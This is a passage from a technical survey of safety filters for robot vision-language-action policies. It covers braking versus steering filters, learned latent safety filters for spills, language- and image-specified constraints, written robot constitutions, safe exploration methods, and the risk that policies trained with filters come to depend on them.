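| Filter | Lifting a cube | Moving a can | Fitting a square nut | Sorting (real) |
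|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 83% | 34% | 77% |
| Barrier function | 11% | 0% | 0% | 43% |
| PACS | 97% | 80% | 30% | 80% |

PACS hardly changed task success, while the barrier filter caused most attempts to fail. Recordings of the arm's path in the sorting task showed that the barrier filter often pushed the arm outside the region covered by the demonstrations. Avoiding the person did not save time, since successful runs averaged 35.8 seconds with the barrier filter and 32.6 seconds with PACS.

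This comparison probably makes barrier filters look weaker than they generally are. In Agarwal's tests, which also used moving hazards, two such filters left π0.5's task success almost unchanged. But the results for PACS are consistent. Across the sorting, handover and feeding tests on real hardware, average task success was 80% with PACS and 79% without it. Runs with PACS had no safety violations, while every unfiltered run had at least one. A violation usually means that the robot moved too fast for its distance from the person, not that it hurt anyone.

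The method works because people move away. If a stationary object such as a vase is in the way, a robot that may only slow down on its planned path will stop in front of it and wait. Römer and colleagues leave stationary obstacles to future work. In the InteR-VLA tests, an obstacle blocked the direct path every time. Braking would have prevented the collisions, but the robot would have been stuck whenever the policy kept planning that path.

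### Choosing another of the policy's own plans

Many VLA models can produce several different plans from the same image, so a filter can look for a safe plan instead of altering an unsafe one. The robot then still carries out a plan the policy proposed. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) tested this idea in simulation. If the policy's first plan would break a safety constraint, the filter simulates 15 others and picks the one with the fewest violations. If none is safe, it also tries lifting the arm.

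On LIBERO's long tasks, the filter raised the share of π0.5's attempts without a violation from 70.5% to 94.0%. Task success fell from 88% to 83%, but the share of attempts that succeeded without a violation rose by 19.5 percentage points. These results are close to the best possible case, because the filter used an exact copy of the simulator to predict each outcome. The filter also took 5 to 8 seconds whenever the first plan was unsafe, while the robot carries out each part of a plan in a quarter of a second.

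In 44% of the situations where the policy's first plan was unsafe, none of its 64 plans was safe. Bolla found that most of the safety gain remained when the filter ignored the policy's other plans and only tried lifting the arm. Training on varied paths might give such a filter more plans to choose from, but Bolla did not test this.

### Training the policy with the filter switched on

The loss of task success is not inevitable. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, proved that a policy can learn to work with a perfect filter at no long-run cost. A perfect filter φ leaves every safe action unchanged and replaces every unsafe one with a safe one. If J is the expected total reward and φ∘π is the policy π running with the filter, then

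$$\max_{\pi}\ J(\varphi\circ\pi) = \max_{\pi\ \text{safe}} J(\pi)$$

The best performance achievable with the filter on equals that of the best safe policy. It cannot be higher, because the filter makes any policy safe, and it cannot be lower, because the filter never changes the best safe policy's actions. Reinforcement learning that finds the best policy with the filter on therefore also finds the best safe behaviour.

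Oh and colleagues trained a simulated car on two tasks with a filter that checked whether the car could still stop safely. They recorded no violations during training, and the car earned at least as much reward as with ordinary training. The theorem does not cover a VLA model that learned from demonstrations before anyone added a filter. Real filters are also imperfect, and one that blocks safe actions can rule out the best route.

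*Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (Mohnot, Helten and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to policies that make a humanoid robot follow a given movement. If the movement leads a hand into an obstacle, the filter holds the hand back, and the policy pushes it forwards again to catch up. This can make the whole robot shake. The policy also cannot prepare for a correction if its input does not include the obstacle.

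Their method, CoFiT, therefore trains the policy with the filter running. The policy's input includes the distance to the nearest constraint, how fast the robot is approaching it and which movements would lead away from it. Training also penalises the policy for needing large corrections. When a real Unitree G1 reached near a basketball, an operator had to stop 5 of 10 runs with the comparison policy because the robot thrashed violently, but none of 10 with CoFiT. The comparison policy had continued training without the filter, so this test does not separate the benefit of the new inputs from that of training with the filter on.

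In simulation, the same policy broke a constraint 19.3% of the time after training with the filter alone, 5.0% with the additional inputs as well, and 1.7% with the penalties too. A second policy improved much less, from 14.2% to 11.3% with the full method. Mohnot and colleagues designed CoFiT for small adjustments and do not expect it to find a way around an obstacle that blocks the whole movement.

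A policy that learns with a filter may come to depend on it. *CBF-RL* (2025) reports that a policy trained with action filtering alone performed well with the filter and much worse without it. Adding a reward for safe behaviour during training largely solved this problem in simulation. Engineers who train with a filter should therefore test what happens when the filter fails, as Huang and colleagues did by switching theirs off.

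### When to brake, when to steer and when to collect data

Braking is the better choice when the obstacle will probably move away and the robot can stop safely. If someone reaches across the table for the salt, the arm can wait with the cup and continue a few seconds later. This requires no new demonstrations if the policy still works after a pause.

If the obstacle stays in place, as a vase does, the robot has to steer around it. A barrier filter can do this if the policy can continue the task from wherever the detour leads. It would be reasonable to brake first and steer only if the path remains blocked, but neither the PACS study nor the InteR-VLA study tested the two kinds of filter together.

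A robot needs new training data when it avoids the obstacle but then cannot finish its task. Engineers can check for this by clearing the table, placing the arm where the filter tends to leave it and letting the policy continue. If the policy fails, a gentler filter may not be enough, and demonstrations along varied paths are a good first remedy. If it succeeds on the clear table but keeps steering back towards the vase when the vase is there, it needs demonstrations of ways round an obstacle, or a filter that plans the detour.

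## Hazards that are hard to define or to see

A filter that only measures the gap between the gripper and an obstacle does not prevent harm that happens without a collision. The robot can still spill a cup of water, tear a cloth by pulling too hard, put a soft toy on a hot stove, or hand someone a knife blade first. Some movements are dangerous only in certain settings, such as carrying water over a laptop rather than a bare table.

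A safety layer can enforce a constraint only if someone has defined it and the robot's sensors can detect when the robot is about to break it. A vase's position and a minimum distance are enough to keep the robot from hitting it. To prevent a spill, engineers would need a formula for how the liquid moves, and an ordinary camera cannot show that a pan is hot. Researchers have therefore tried to learn such constraints from examples or to write them in plain language.

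### Learning what leads to a spill

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, introduced the latent safety filter. Their Franka arm had to handle an open bag of Skittles, which are small round sweets, without spilling any. The motion of a soft bag full of sweets is very hard to put into equations, but anyone can look at a photograph and say whether there are sweets on the table. They built the filter in four steps:

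1. **Learn a world model.** An encoder turns the camera images into a set of numbers z, called the latent state, and another network predicts how z changes after an action. The training data contained 1,000 runs of random movements, 150 in which a person lifted the bag safely and 150 with spills.
2. **Label failures.** People marked the images that showed a spill. From these labels, a classifier learned to give each latent state a safety margin ℓ(z), which is positive for safe states and negative for failures.
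3. **Calculate the reachability value.** By trial and error inside the world model, a network learns the value V(z), using nearly the same equation as ShieldVLA's critic. A fallback policy learns the actions that keep this value as high as possible.
4. **Override the policy.** Fifteen times a second, the world model predicts the result of the next action. If the predicted value is too low, the fallback policy takes over:

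$$a = \begin{cases} a_{\text{policy}} & \text{if } V\big(f(z, a_{\text{policy}})\big) > \varepsilon \\ \pi_{\text{safe}}(z) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here f is the world model's prediction, π_safe the fallback policy and ε a small positive threshold, 0.3 on the real robot.

The classifier alone would react too late, because it detects a spill only once the sweets are on the table. In a simulated task, for example, the robot had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking them over, though it could touch, push and tilt them. In one recorded failure, the red blocks had fallen by step 28, but the value was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip. The filter has to intervene while the value is still positive.

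Over 50 simulated attempts, the filter reduced the share with a fallen block from 36% to 20% and raised safe success from 64% to 80%. That difference of eight attempts could be chance, but the evidence from the real arm is stronger. To get a reliably bad policy, Nakamura and colleagues trained one on demonstrations of people lifting the bag by its closed end while the opening was sealed. With an open bag, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. Three of those four spills were of a single sweet. The filter did not hinder a well-trained policy, which dropped one sweet in 15 runs with or without it.

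The same filter also prevented spills from Skittles bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth. But it failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the encoder represented the new bags as similar, but the world model had never learned how they move.

### When the world model's predictions are unreliable

A world model can also make a dangerous action look safe. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, describe a simulated car that drives into a forbidden area missing from the training data. The model predicts that the car will suddenly reappear in a safe place, so a filter that relies on this prediction would let it drive on.

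Their method, UNISafe, adds several networks that all predict the next latent state. They tend to agree where there is plenty of training data and disagree where there is little. UNISafe measures this disagreement as u and treats too much of it as a failure:

$$\tilde\ell(z,u) = \min\big\{\ell(z),\ \kappa\,(u_{\max}-u)\big\}$$

With κ = 1 and a disagreement limit u_max of 1.0, a state with a comfortable margin of 0.8 but a disagreement of 1.3 gets a combined margin of −0.3. The reachability calculation then steers the robot away from unfamiliar situations as well as known failures.

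Seo and colleagues set the limit with a statistical method called conformal prediction. In a test with the block-stacking game Jenga, they kept 30 runs out of training. For each run, they found the level of disagreement that 90% of its steps stayed below, then used the 28th smallest of these 30 levels as the limit. In at least 90% of new runs of the same kind, at least 90% of the steps should then stay below it. This guarantee restricts false alarms in familiar situations, but not how often the filter misses a danger.

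Seo and colleagues then replayed 50 recorded movements that had toppled the Jenga tower. The tower fell in 82% of replays with the original kind of filter and in 8% with UNISafe. This caution also had a drawback, which appeared in a simulated task of pulling the middle block from a stack of three. The task involved two policies, one trained by reinforcement learning and the other by imitation.

| Policy | Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished |
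|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| | Original latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| | UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Imitation | None | 52% | 44% | 4% |
| | Original latent filter | 42% | 51% | 7% |
| | UNISafe | 57% | 15% | 28% |

The original filter made the imitation policy fail slightly more often, so a learned filter can do harm if its predictions are wrong. UNISafe cut failures by about two-thirds but left more than a quarter of attempts unfinished. It overrode the policy in about 38% of steps, compared with 9% for the original filter.

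If the networks' predictions disagree too much even for the fallback action, the robot halts and asks for help. In the Jenga test, it continued when one block had a new colour but halted when the scene looked very different. The networks can also all make the same wrong prediction, and Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the world model can be inaccurate even in familiar situations. This might happen with a bag that looks familiar but moves differently.

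### Preventing the spill without preventing the lift

When the policy tries to lift the bag by the wrong end, the filter switches to the fallback policy, which keeps the bag down. The same thing happens when the policy tries again, so the bag stays on the table.

Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, replaced the switch with a barrier condition that looks for the smallest sufficient change to the policy's action. An action a is acceptable if

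$$Q(z,a) - \varepsilon \ \ge\ \rho\,\big[\,Q(z,a_{\text{safe}}) - \varepsilon\,\big]$$

where Q is the reachability value after taking that action, a_safe the fallback policy's action and ρ the share of the safest possible margin that the robot must keep. With ε = 0.05, ρ = 0.85 and a value of 0.45 for the safest action, any action with a value of at least 0.39 is acceptable. The filter tries up to 7,600 actions in about 10 milliseconds and picks the acceptable one closest to the policy's request.

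This rule needs a value that changes gradually from one action to the next. A classifier trained on yes-or-no labels tends to jump from "safe" to "failed", so almost every action gets the same high value until just before the spill. The researchers therefore penalised steep changes in the classifier's output during training, which required no new labels. They also trained the value network on the task policy's own actions, because otherwise it would have learned mostly from the fallback policy's cautious ones.

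They tested the filters with 20 runs from each of three starting positions. The policy had learned from both safe and unsafe demonstrations.

| Filter | Classifier output | Spilled | Never lifted | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching | Gradual | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Smallest change | Abrupt | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Smallest change | Gradual | 0% | 20% | 80% |

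All three filters prevented every spill, but two of them only turned spills into failed lifts. Neither the new rule nor the gradual output was enough alone, but together they doubled the rate of safe success. Even with no spills in sixty runs, the true spill rate could still be as high as about 5%.

The remaining failed lifts all came from one starting position, where the robot did not lift the bag in 12 of 20 runs. From there, the filter sometimes moved the arm into situations the policy had not learned to handle. Varied demonstrations solved the same problem for obstacle filters.

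### Constraints set by a picture or a sentence

A filter trained only to prevent spills does not protect against a different hazard that the user notices after training. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user set a constraint while the robot is in use by providing an image of what should not happen. A network measures how similar the current latent state is to that image. If the similarity is above a calibrated threshold, the state counts as a failure. During training, any image from the world model's data can serve as the forbidden image, so the filter learns to avoid many different outcomes.

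The similarity measure needs its own training, because images that look alike can differ in the one detail that matters for safety. In a simulated driving task, the filter classified 48% of unsafe states as safe when it used the world model's raw features, compared with 8% when it used the trained measure.

Agrawal and colleagues tested AnySafe on a real arm that swept small objects across a table. The user specified a forbidden area by providing a picture of the objects in it. The team replayed 30 movements that swept the objects towards such an area, and with the filter running, the objects came too close less than 2% of the time. AnySafe also recognised a forbidden area between two others, which three separate filters with fixed areas all missed. However, the tests used only pictures of the kind that the world model had seen in training, and a picture is a poor way to express a rule such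 as "move slowly near the baby".

In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) used sentences instead, such as "avoid the milk box and the wine bottle". They argue that a separate filter is necessary because VLA models often fail to follow safety instructions. Their filter takes its input from π0.5, which combines the images, the sentence and the robot's joint positions into one set of features.

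In simulation, the filter reduced collisions from 76% to 46% of attempts when the robot moved a block to a target area, but success fell from 100% to 40%. When the robot wiped a table, collisions fell from 84% to 72% of attempts, and the share of dirt it removed fell from 62% to 6%. Poor vision explains only part of the remaining collisions, since they still occurred in 46% of block-moving attempts and 48% of wiping attempts when the filter had exact object positions.

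Tabbara and colleagues tested whether the filter followed the sentence or avoided everything. They placed two objects in each scene, named only one as an obstacle, and steered the robot towards each object in turn.

| Task | Objects | Robot touches the named obstacle | Robot touches the other object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a block | Seen in training | 26% | 74% |
| | New | 52% | 60% |
| Wiping | Seen in training | 38% | 56% |
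| | New | 56% | 70% |

With familiar objects, the filter clearly distinguished between the two, at least in the block-moving task. With new objects, the gap shrank from 48 points to 8, so the sentence made little difference. The results were better for a constraint on which coloured block to pick up next. With three blocks, the robot followed the prescribed order in 80% of attempts with familiar colours and 82% with new ones. With four blocks, it did so in 64% of attempts with familiar colours but only 44% with new ones.

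All these constraints concern where the robot goes or what it grasps, and the simulator supplied exact distances for training. Spills and unstable stacks would need a different source of labels. Tabbara and colleagues tested how well eleven vision-language models recognise such violations, using 250 images with a violation and 250 without. The most accurate, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 95.2% of the safe images but only 56.4% of the violations. RoboBrain2.0-32B found 85.6% of the violations but wrongly flagged 64.4% of the safe images. The test may be unusually hard, because moving an object counted as a violation and a single image does not show where the object was before. Newer models may do better. But a filter that misses almost half of violations would give little protection. ShieldVLA could work with a weak judge because it used one only in training.

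### Using the policy's own attention

Ordinary obstacles can be hard to identify too. AEGIS uses a vision-language model to identify the obstacle once, at the start. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the VLA model itself contains this information. An attention head is a part of the network that determines how strongly each region of an image influences the result. In π0.5, one such head gives particular weight to the object the robot is about to reach for.

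The KNOWS filter reads this head at every step and treats every object except the one that stands out as an obstacle. If no object stands out, it treats them all as obstacles. Reading the head takes 0.8 milliseconds. The whole system, including a program that tracks the objects, takes 49 milliseconds, just within the robot's 50-millisecond control cycle.

Park and colleagues tested KNOWS on SafeLIBERO, to which they added moving obstacles. For comparison, they gave another filter the obstacle's exact starting position but no updates. Each cell gives the collision rate, then the safe success rate, averaged over the task groups.

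| Filter | Stationary obstacles | Moving obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% / 15.8% | 76.3% / 21.4% |
| Position fixed at the start | 20.8% / 59.4% | 70.8% / 25.5% |
| KNOWS | 27.4% / 56.8% | 26.9% / 55.8% |

With stationary obstacles, KNOWS did almost as well as a filter given exact information from the simulator. With moving obstacles, it did much better than that filter, but this may be mostly because it tracked them, which the filter could not do. The test does not show how much KNOWS gains from reading the attention head.

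KNOWS also depends on the policy picking the right object. Some policies in *LIBERO-Safety* smoothly grasped the wrong one. KNOWS would probably allow this, because it exempts whatever the policy is reaching for. For the same reason, it would not stop a robot from picking up a hot pan.

### Written rules for robots

Nakamura and colleagues could record 150 spills because a spilled sweet does no harm. The same approach would not work for a knife held the wrong way round, because recording failures would mean letting people get hurt. People can describe such hazards in words, though, and large language models have learned a great deal about them from text.

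*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "semantic safety" for common-sense constraints that are too numerous to list. For example, a robot must not serve peanuts to someone with a nut allergy or point a knife at a person. The paper's method gives the model controlling the robot a constitution, a list of written rules that it must check each instruction against. In one example, a robot chef was told to leave the kitchen with the stove still on. The model flagged this as breaking a rule about fire hazards and proposed turning the stove off first.

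Sermanet and colleagues generated most of the rules automatically. They used a vision-language model to suggest a dangerous addition to an ordinary photograph, such as a chainsaw on the table, and an image generator to make the change. They then used the vision-language model to describe several situations for the new picture, give desirable and undesirable instructions for each, and write rules against the undesirable ones. The situation matters because cutting off a table leg with a chainsaw is reasonable for a demolition robot but not for a robot butler.

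The same process produced the ASIMOV benchmark, which also includes questions based on hospital reports of injuries. Agreement with people about which instructions were undesirable reached 84.3% with the best generated constitution, higher than with human-written rules or no rules. Automatically rewriting one constitution to cover difficult cases raised agreement from 68.7% to 80.6%. Written rules are also easy to inspect and change, unlike a network's parameters.

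An agreement rate of 84.3% means that about one judgement in six is wrong. The judgements also concern instructions, not movements. Even a sensible rule such as "carry the wine glass upright" needs another layer to measure the tilt and correct the arm. Many dangers arise while the robot carries out an instruction that sounds harmless, such as "bring me the knife".

A later version of the benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, is closer to physical action. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) describes tests of whether models can follow the limits of a particular robot's body and recognise danger in videos. In one test, the model must identify the last moment at which someone could have prevented an injury, which is similar to the point where the reachability value reaches zero. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots in use, models understood risks better in text than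 in video and reasoned poorly about the limits of specific robots. Smaller models that can run on the robot scored lower than large ones in the cloud. *ARC* also reports that a further version, ASIMOV-Agentic, came out with Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026.

### Dangers that depend on connections and history

*Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that has to move a desk lamp whose cord has looped round the handle of a glass pitcher near the table's edge. The arm can stay well clear of the pitcher and still pull it to the floor. A filter could recognise both objects and measure every distance correctly without preventing this, because the danger comes from the cord connecting them.

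Other dangers depend on what happened earlier. Suppose a robot wipes up paint with a dark cloth and has to stop while rinsing it. Later, someone asks it to wipe a light-coloured chair. The folded cloth looks clean, and the robot's task record may list it as cleaned. Tsai and colleagues argue that a restriction should stay in place until there is evidence that the physical condition has changed, so the robot should check the cloth or take another one.

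A constraint can also be correct but come too late. A robot that cancels a task while holding a hot drink still has to put the drink down somewhere safe, so cancelling the task does not end the danger. Tsai and colleagues therefore ask whether a protection's constraints still fit the situation and whether the robot still has a way to satisfy them.

Their examples are thought experiments, but they also describe some robot tests that support the emphasis on interpretation. One filter moved a real arm differently depending on whether it held a dry sponge or a cup of water, and kept a metal cup out of a microwave. Another system, CORE, works out rules for a four-legged robot from camera images. In 30 trials, all of its remaining failures came from misunderstanding the scene or drawing the boundary in the wrong place, and none from failing to enforce a correct boundary.

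### How much of the guarantee remains

Learned constraints cover dangers that no distance formula can describe, but they weaken the main argument for a runtime layer, which is that engineers can check it. The proof behind AEGIS assumes, among other things, that an ellipsoid encloses the whole obstacle, which someone can check by measuring the obstacle. A latent filter is correct only if the world model, the failure classifier and the value network are all accurate enough, which nobody can verify by inspection. Nakamura and colleagues say their filter lacks formal assurances for this reason. Engineers have to estimate a latent filter's failure rate from trials, as they would for the policy.

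A learned filter can still be worth having because it can learn from spills and toppled blocks that are missing from the policy's demonstrations, and the same filter can protect several policies. But it is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the policy. The language-conditioned filter and KNOWS both rely on π0.5's internal features, so if π0.5 misinterprets a scene, the policy and its filter may fail together. An independent perception system would take more computation but make such joint failures less likely.

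Replacing a vague hazard with a measurable limit can keep some of the guarantee. A cup that stays within 15 degrees of upright and accelerates gently is unlikely to spill unless it is very full, and a conventional filter can enforce both limits. These limits will sometimes be stricter than necessary, for instance when the cup has a lid. The open bag of sweets has no such simple limit, because the angle at which it spills depends on how the bag folds in the gripper.

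## Learning from failures without causing harm

The latent safety filter was trained on spilled sweets, which do less harm than most failures. A safety critic still has to learn where the boundary of safety lies, and a policy that learns by trial and error will cross that boundary many times. Safe exploration means collecting this experience without the damage. One way is to practise inside a world model, as SafeDojo does, but the world model needs recorded failures too.

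| Approach | Where the failures happen | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery policy | Nowhere, if it takes over in time | It needs an early and reliable warning |
| Staged failures | On the real robot, with a person steering | They cover only failures that people think of |
| Digital twin | In a computer copy of the workspace | The copy may get contact wrong |
| Hard limits | On the real robot, at a harmless boundary | Harm can still occur inside the limits |

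### A recovery policy for a walking robot

*Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* (Yang, 2022) describes how Google researchers taught a real four-legged robot new ways of moving. A learner policy tried out movements, and when the robot's body sank too low or tilted too far, a recovery policy took over and steadied it. The learner regained control once a simplified model of the robot's motion predicted that the robot would stay upright.

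The robot learned an energy-saving walk and a narrow "catwalk" gait without falling. It fell four times when balancing on two legs, which it had first practised in simulation. The learner also received a penalty whenever it triggered the recovery policy. For the energy-saving walk, use of the recovery policy dropped from 20% to almost zero, but for balancing it dropped only from 82.5% to 67.5%.

Falls are relatively easy to prevent because the robot's tilt gives a warning and engineers can model its body well. They can't model as well how a glass will slide when an arm pushes it.

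### Failure-Aware RL

Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Aware RL*, replaced the motion model with a learned world model. Their method starts with a policy trained on demonstrations and improves it by trial and error. It tries to avoid failures that need a person's help, such as a broken glass or a ball that has rolled out of reach. Their benchmark, FailureBench, has four simulated tasks:

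- **Bounded Push:** push a puck to a target without pushing it out of the workspace.
- **Bounded Soccer:** hit a ball into a goal without letting it roll out of bounds.
- **Fragile Push Wall:** push a fragile object to a target behind a wall without hitting the wall.
- **Obstructed Push:** push an object to a target without hitting a vase.

Three components learn before practice begins. The task policy learns from 20 medium-quality demonstrations, and the recovery policy learns from 120 scripted examples of escaping a near-failure. The world model learns from the task demonstrations and from 20,000 to 200,000 recorded steps that include failures. The researchers produced these failures by adding random noise to the task policy's actions in simulation.

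During practice, the world model predicts what would happen over the next few steps if the task policy continued. The safety critic adds up the predicted failures:

$$C_H = \sum_{i=0}^{H} \gamma^{\,i}\, \hat c_{t+i}$$

Here ĉ is the predicted chance of failure at each step, H the number of steps ahead and γ a discount factor. If the total exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy chooses the action instead of the task policy. With γ = 0.9 and predicted chances of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.6, the total is 0.05 + 0.18 + 0.49 = 0.72, which would trigger a recovery if the threshold were 0.5. The world model and the recovery policy stay fixed while the task policy learns.

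Over a million steps of practice, this reduced the number of failed episodes by 43.6% on average, compared with the same training without protection. The next table gives the number of failed episodes for the full method and for two versions, each with one part replaced.

| Task | Full method | Critic without a world model | Planning instead of a recovery policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded Push | 951 | 1,251 | 1,112 |
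| Bounded Soccer | 879 | 1,687 | 2,023 |
| Fragile Push Wall | 3,393 | 4,234 | 3,753 |
| Obstructed Push | 1,915 | 2,175 | 2,229 |

Both parts helped most with the rolling ball. In the vase task, the differences were smaller than the variation between training runs. Even with the full method, the robot hit the simulated vase in about 1,900 episodes, which would be far too many on real hardware.

The tests on a real robot were much shorter, with 50 practice episodes for each of three tasks on a Franka arm. People first spent 30 to 60 minutes per task steering the arm through successes, recoveries and deliberate failures. The wall task used a stand-in for a fragile object. The number of individual steps at which the robot was failing during practice fell by 73.1%, but this does not measure how often a person had to intervene.

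Li and colleagues also report that their own policies improved by an average of 11.3% during practice. By the same calculation, the unprotected policies improved by about 15%, although they finished with lower scores on two of the three tasks. The evidence therefore supports the claim that the method makes practice safer, but not that it speeds up learning.

In simulation, three standard methods for constrained reinforcement learning did far worse than Failure-Aware RL when they started from the same trained policy. Li and colleagues suggest that such methods are fundamentally incompatible with policies already trained on demonstrations. SafeVLA is a counterexample, since it used constrained training to make an imitation-trained policy safer and more successful.

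### Failures in a digital twin

Ahmed and Begum (2026) collected failures in a digital twin, a computer copy of the real workspace, for their Robotics: Science and Systems conference paper *TAIL-Safe*. They built the twin in about 20 minutes from 100 photographs, using Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small coloured blobs that a computer can draw from any angle. The images are realistic enough for a policy trained on real camera images.

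One policy had learned from 45 demonstrations to pick a particular sweet from a cluttered table, and another to put an object in a bowl. In the twin, Ahmed and Begum moved objects by up to 5 centimetres, turned them by up to 30 degrees and disturbed the policies' actions. About 40% of the roughly 500 runs per task failed.

Each step of a run receives a score h based on whether the target is in view, whether the image resembles the training images, and whether the gripper is well placed for a grasp. A network learns how much each criterion should count at each stage, since the gripper inevitably blocks the view during a grasp. The computer then works backwards from the end of the run:

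$$y_T = \pm 1, \qquad y_t = \min\{h_t,\ \gamma\, y_{t+1}\}$$

The final label is +1 for success and −1 for failure. If a run fails 20 steps from now and γ is 0.99, the current label is at most −0.99²⁰, or about −0.82, however good the current image looks. A second network, Q, learns to predict these labels. It resembles the reachability value, but it predicts what happens if the policy keeps acting as it usually does. A negative score therefore means this policy will probably fail, even if a better one could still succeed.

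On the real robot, a negative score triggers a correction. The filter changes the action in small steps in the direction that raises the score fastest:

$$a \leftarrow a + \eta\,\frac{\nabla_a Q(s,a)}{\lVert \nabla_a Q(s,a)\rVert}$$

It stops when the score is no longer negative, or after ten steps. This requires a score that rises steadily towards safe actions, so training makes Q peak at actions from successful runs and fall off around them. For comparison, Ahmed and Begum trained an ordinary safe-or-unsafe classifier. It detected danger almost as well, but its output barely changed across the unsafe region, and only 6.9% of its corrections led to a safe action. The figure for TAIL-Safe was 100%, but its own Q function was used to decide which actions were safe.

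With the filter, task success rose from 20–25% to 100%, both in the twin and in 50 real runs per task. After 50 successes in a row, the true failure rate could still be almost 6%. The reported 25% success rate without the filter would mean 12.5 successes in 50 real runs, so at least one of those numbers is wrong, but the improvement is too large to depend on this error.

The tests used the same range of object movements as the training data, and Ahmed and Begum found the score unreliable outside that range. They also define safety as finishing the task, so their three criteria would not stop the arm from knocking over a vase on the way to the sweet. Engineers would have to add a criterion to prevent that.

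### Limits that end an attempt

*ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) let AI coding agents run robot practice on real hardware. The agents wrote training code, started attempts on up to eight two-armed robot stations and studied the results. The tasks included putting pins into 4-millimetre holes and cutting a zip tie.

Before practice, the agents used human feedback to set limits on where and how the arms could move. If an arm breaks a limit, the attempt ends and counts as a failure, and a program resets the scene. Each limit must leave the arm enough distance to stop before it does harm. The gripper closes with limited force rather than to a fixed width, so after a bad contact it stalls instead of damaging the robot or the parts.

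Ending an attempt when the robot breaks a limit can also teach it to break limits. If the robot loses one point for every step, as in *π∗0.6*, and has 100 steps left, it can avoid losing up to 100 points by breaking a limit immediately. The penalty for breaking the limit has to be larger than that.

The coding agents reached a 99% success rate when each attempt could include up to eight tries. Xiao and colleagues do not report how often the robots broke a limit or damaged something, so their results show that robots can practise without constant supervision but not how safely they do so.

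### Returning interventions to the training set

When a person or a filter corrects a robot in time, the training set gains an example of a near-failure that caused no damage. DAgger uses the expert's corrections as new demonstrations. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, by Li and colleagues, describes two other methods. APO labels the correction as desirable and the robot's preceding actions as undesirable, so the policy also learns what to avoid. These labels could be misleading if the person reacts late, because the decisive mistake may have come much earlier. Hi-ORS leaves out unsuccessful runs and keeps corrected runs that succeeded, which gives cleaner data but discards information about mistakes.

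ENPIRE records whether a person or the policy controlled each step. It stores the human steps separately so that every training batch includes some, even though the robot's own attempts are far more numerous.

A filter's corrections can mislead the critic if the computer records the wrong action. Suppose the policy requests 0.5 metres per second towards the vase, the filter allows only 0.1, and nothing breaks. If the computer records 0.5 as the action, the critic learns that rushing at the vase is harmless. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore recommends training the critic on the action that the robot actually carried out. However, some training methods can learn only from the policy's own proposals, so they need another way to discourage unsafe requests.

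As a policy improves, it fails less often, so a critic trained mostly on recent data may become worse at recognising failures. *FAITH* (2026) describes a method that keeps old failures and near-failures in the training data for this reason.

### When a policy depends on its filter

A filter can prevent harm during practice, but critics object that the policy may then never learn to be safe by itself. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, tested this with a simulated drone that had to fly a figure of eight within limits on its position, speed and tilt. They trained some policies with a filter and subtracted a penalty for each correction:

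$$r' = r - \alpha\,\lVert u_{\text{policy}} - u_{\text{safe}}\rVert^2$$

The penalty grows with the size of the correction, and α sets its weight. The scores below measure how closely the drone followed the route, with a maximum of 250.

| Training | Score with filter | Score without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
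| Filter, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, α = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With a small penalty, the policy relied on the filter so heavily that it could hardly fly without it. With a larger penalty (α = 10), it flew equally well on average with or without the filter, and its score with the filter was less than 2% below the best. But every policy still broke some limits when the filter was off. During training, violations occurred in 0.22% of steps with the filter, compared with 82.8% without it.

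*CBF-RL* reports similar results for a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles. A policy trained with only a filter succeeded in 98.8% of attempts with the filter on but 38.7% with it off, compared with 51.4% for a policy trained with neither a filter nor a penalty. With the filter off, a policy trained with both succeeded in 92.7% of attempts and one trained with only the penalty in 91.9%, so nearly all of the improvement that remained without the filter came from the penalty. The filter mainly helped by preventing violations during training.

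Penalising agents for blocked actions does not always teach them to act safely without the shield. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), agents learned to play a snake game with a shield. When it was removed, they broke the safety rule more often than agents that had trained without one, even when they had lost 100 points for each blocked action. This penalty was fixed, whereas the drone's grew with the size of the correction, which may partly explain the different results. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) suggests applying the shield less and less often during training until it is off. This lets the agent experience some failures, so it suits only tasks where failures do little harm.

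Another response is to keep the filter permanently. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained four-legged robots for a touchdown game in which a robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. They used the same filter in training and in play. In simulation, their policy won more often than policies from eight other safe-learning methods.

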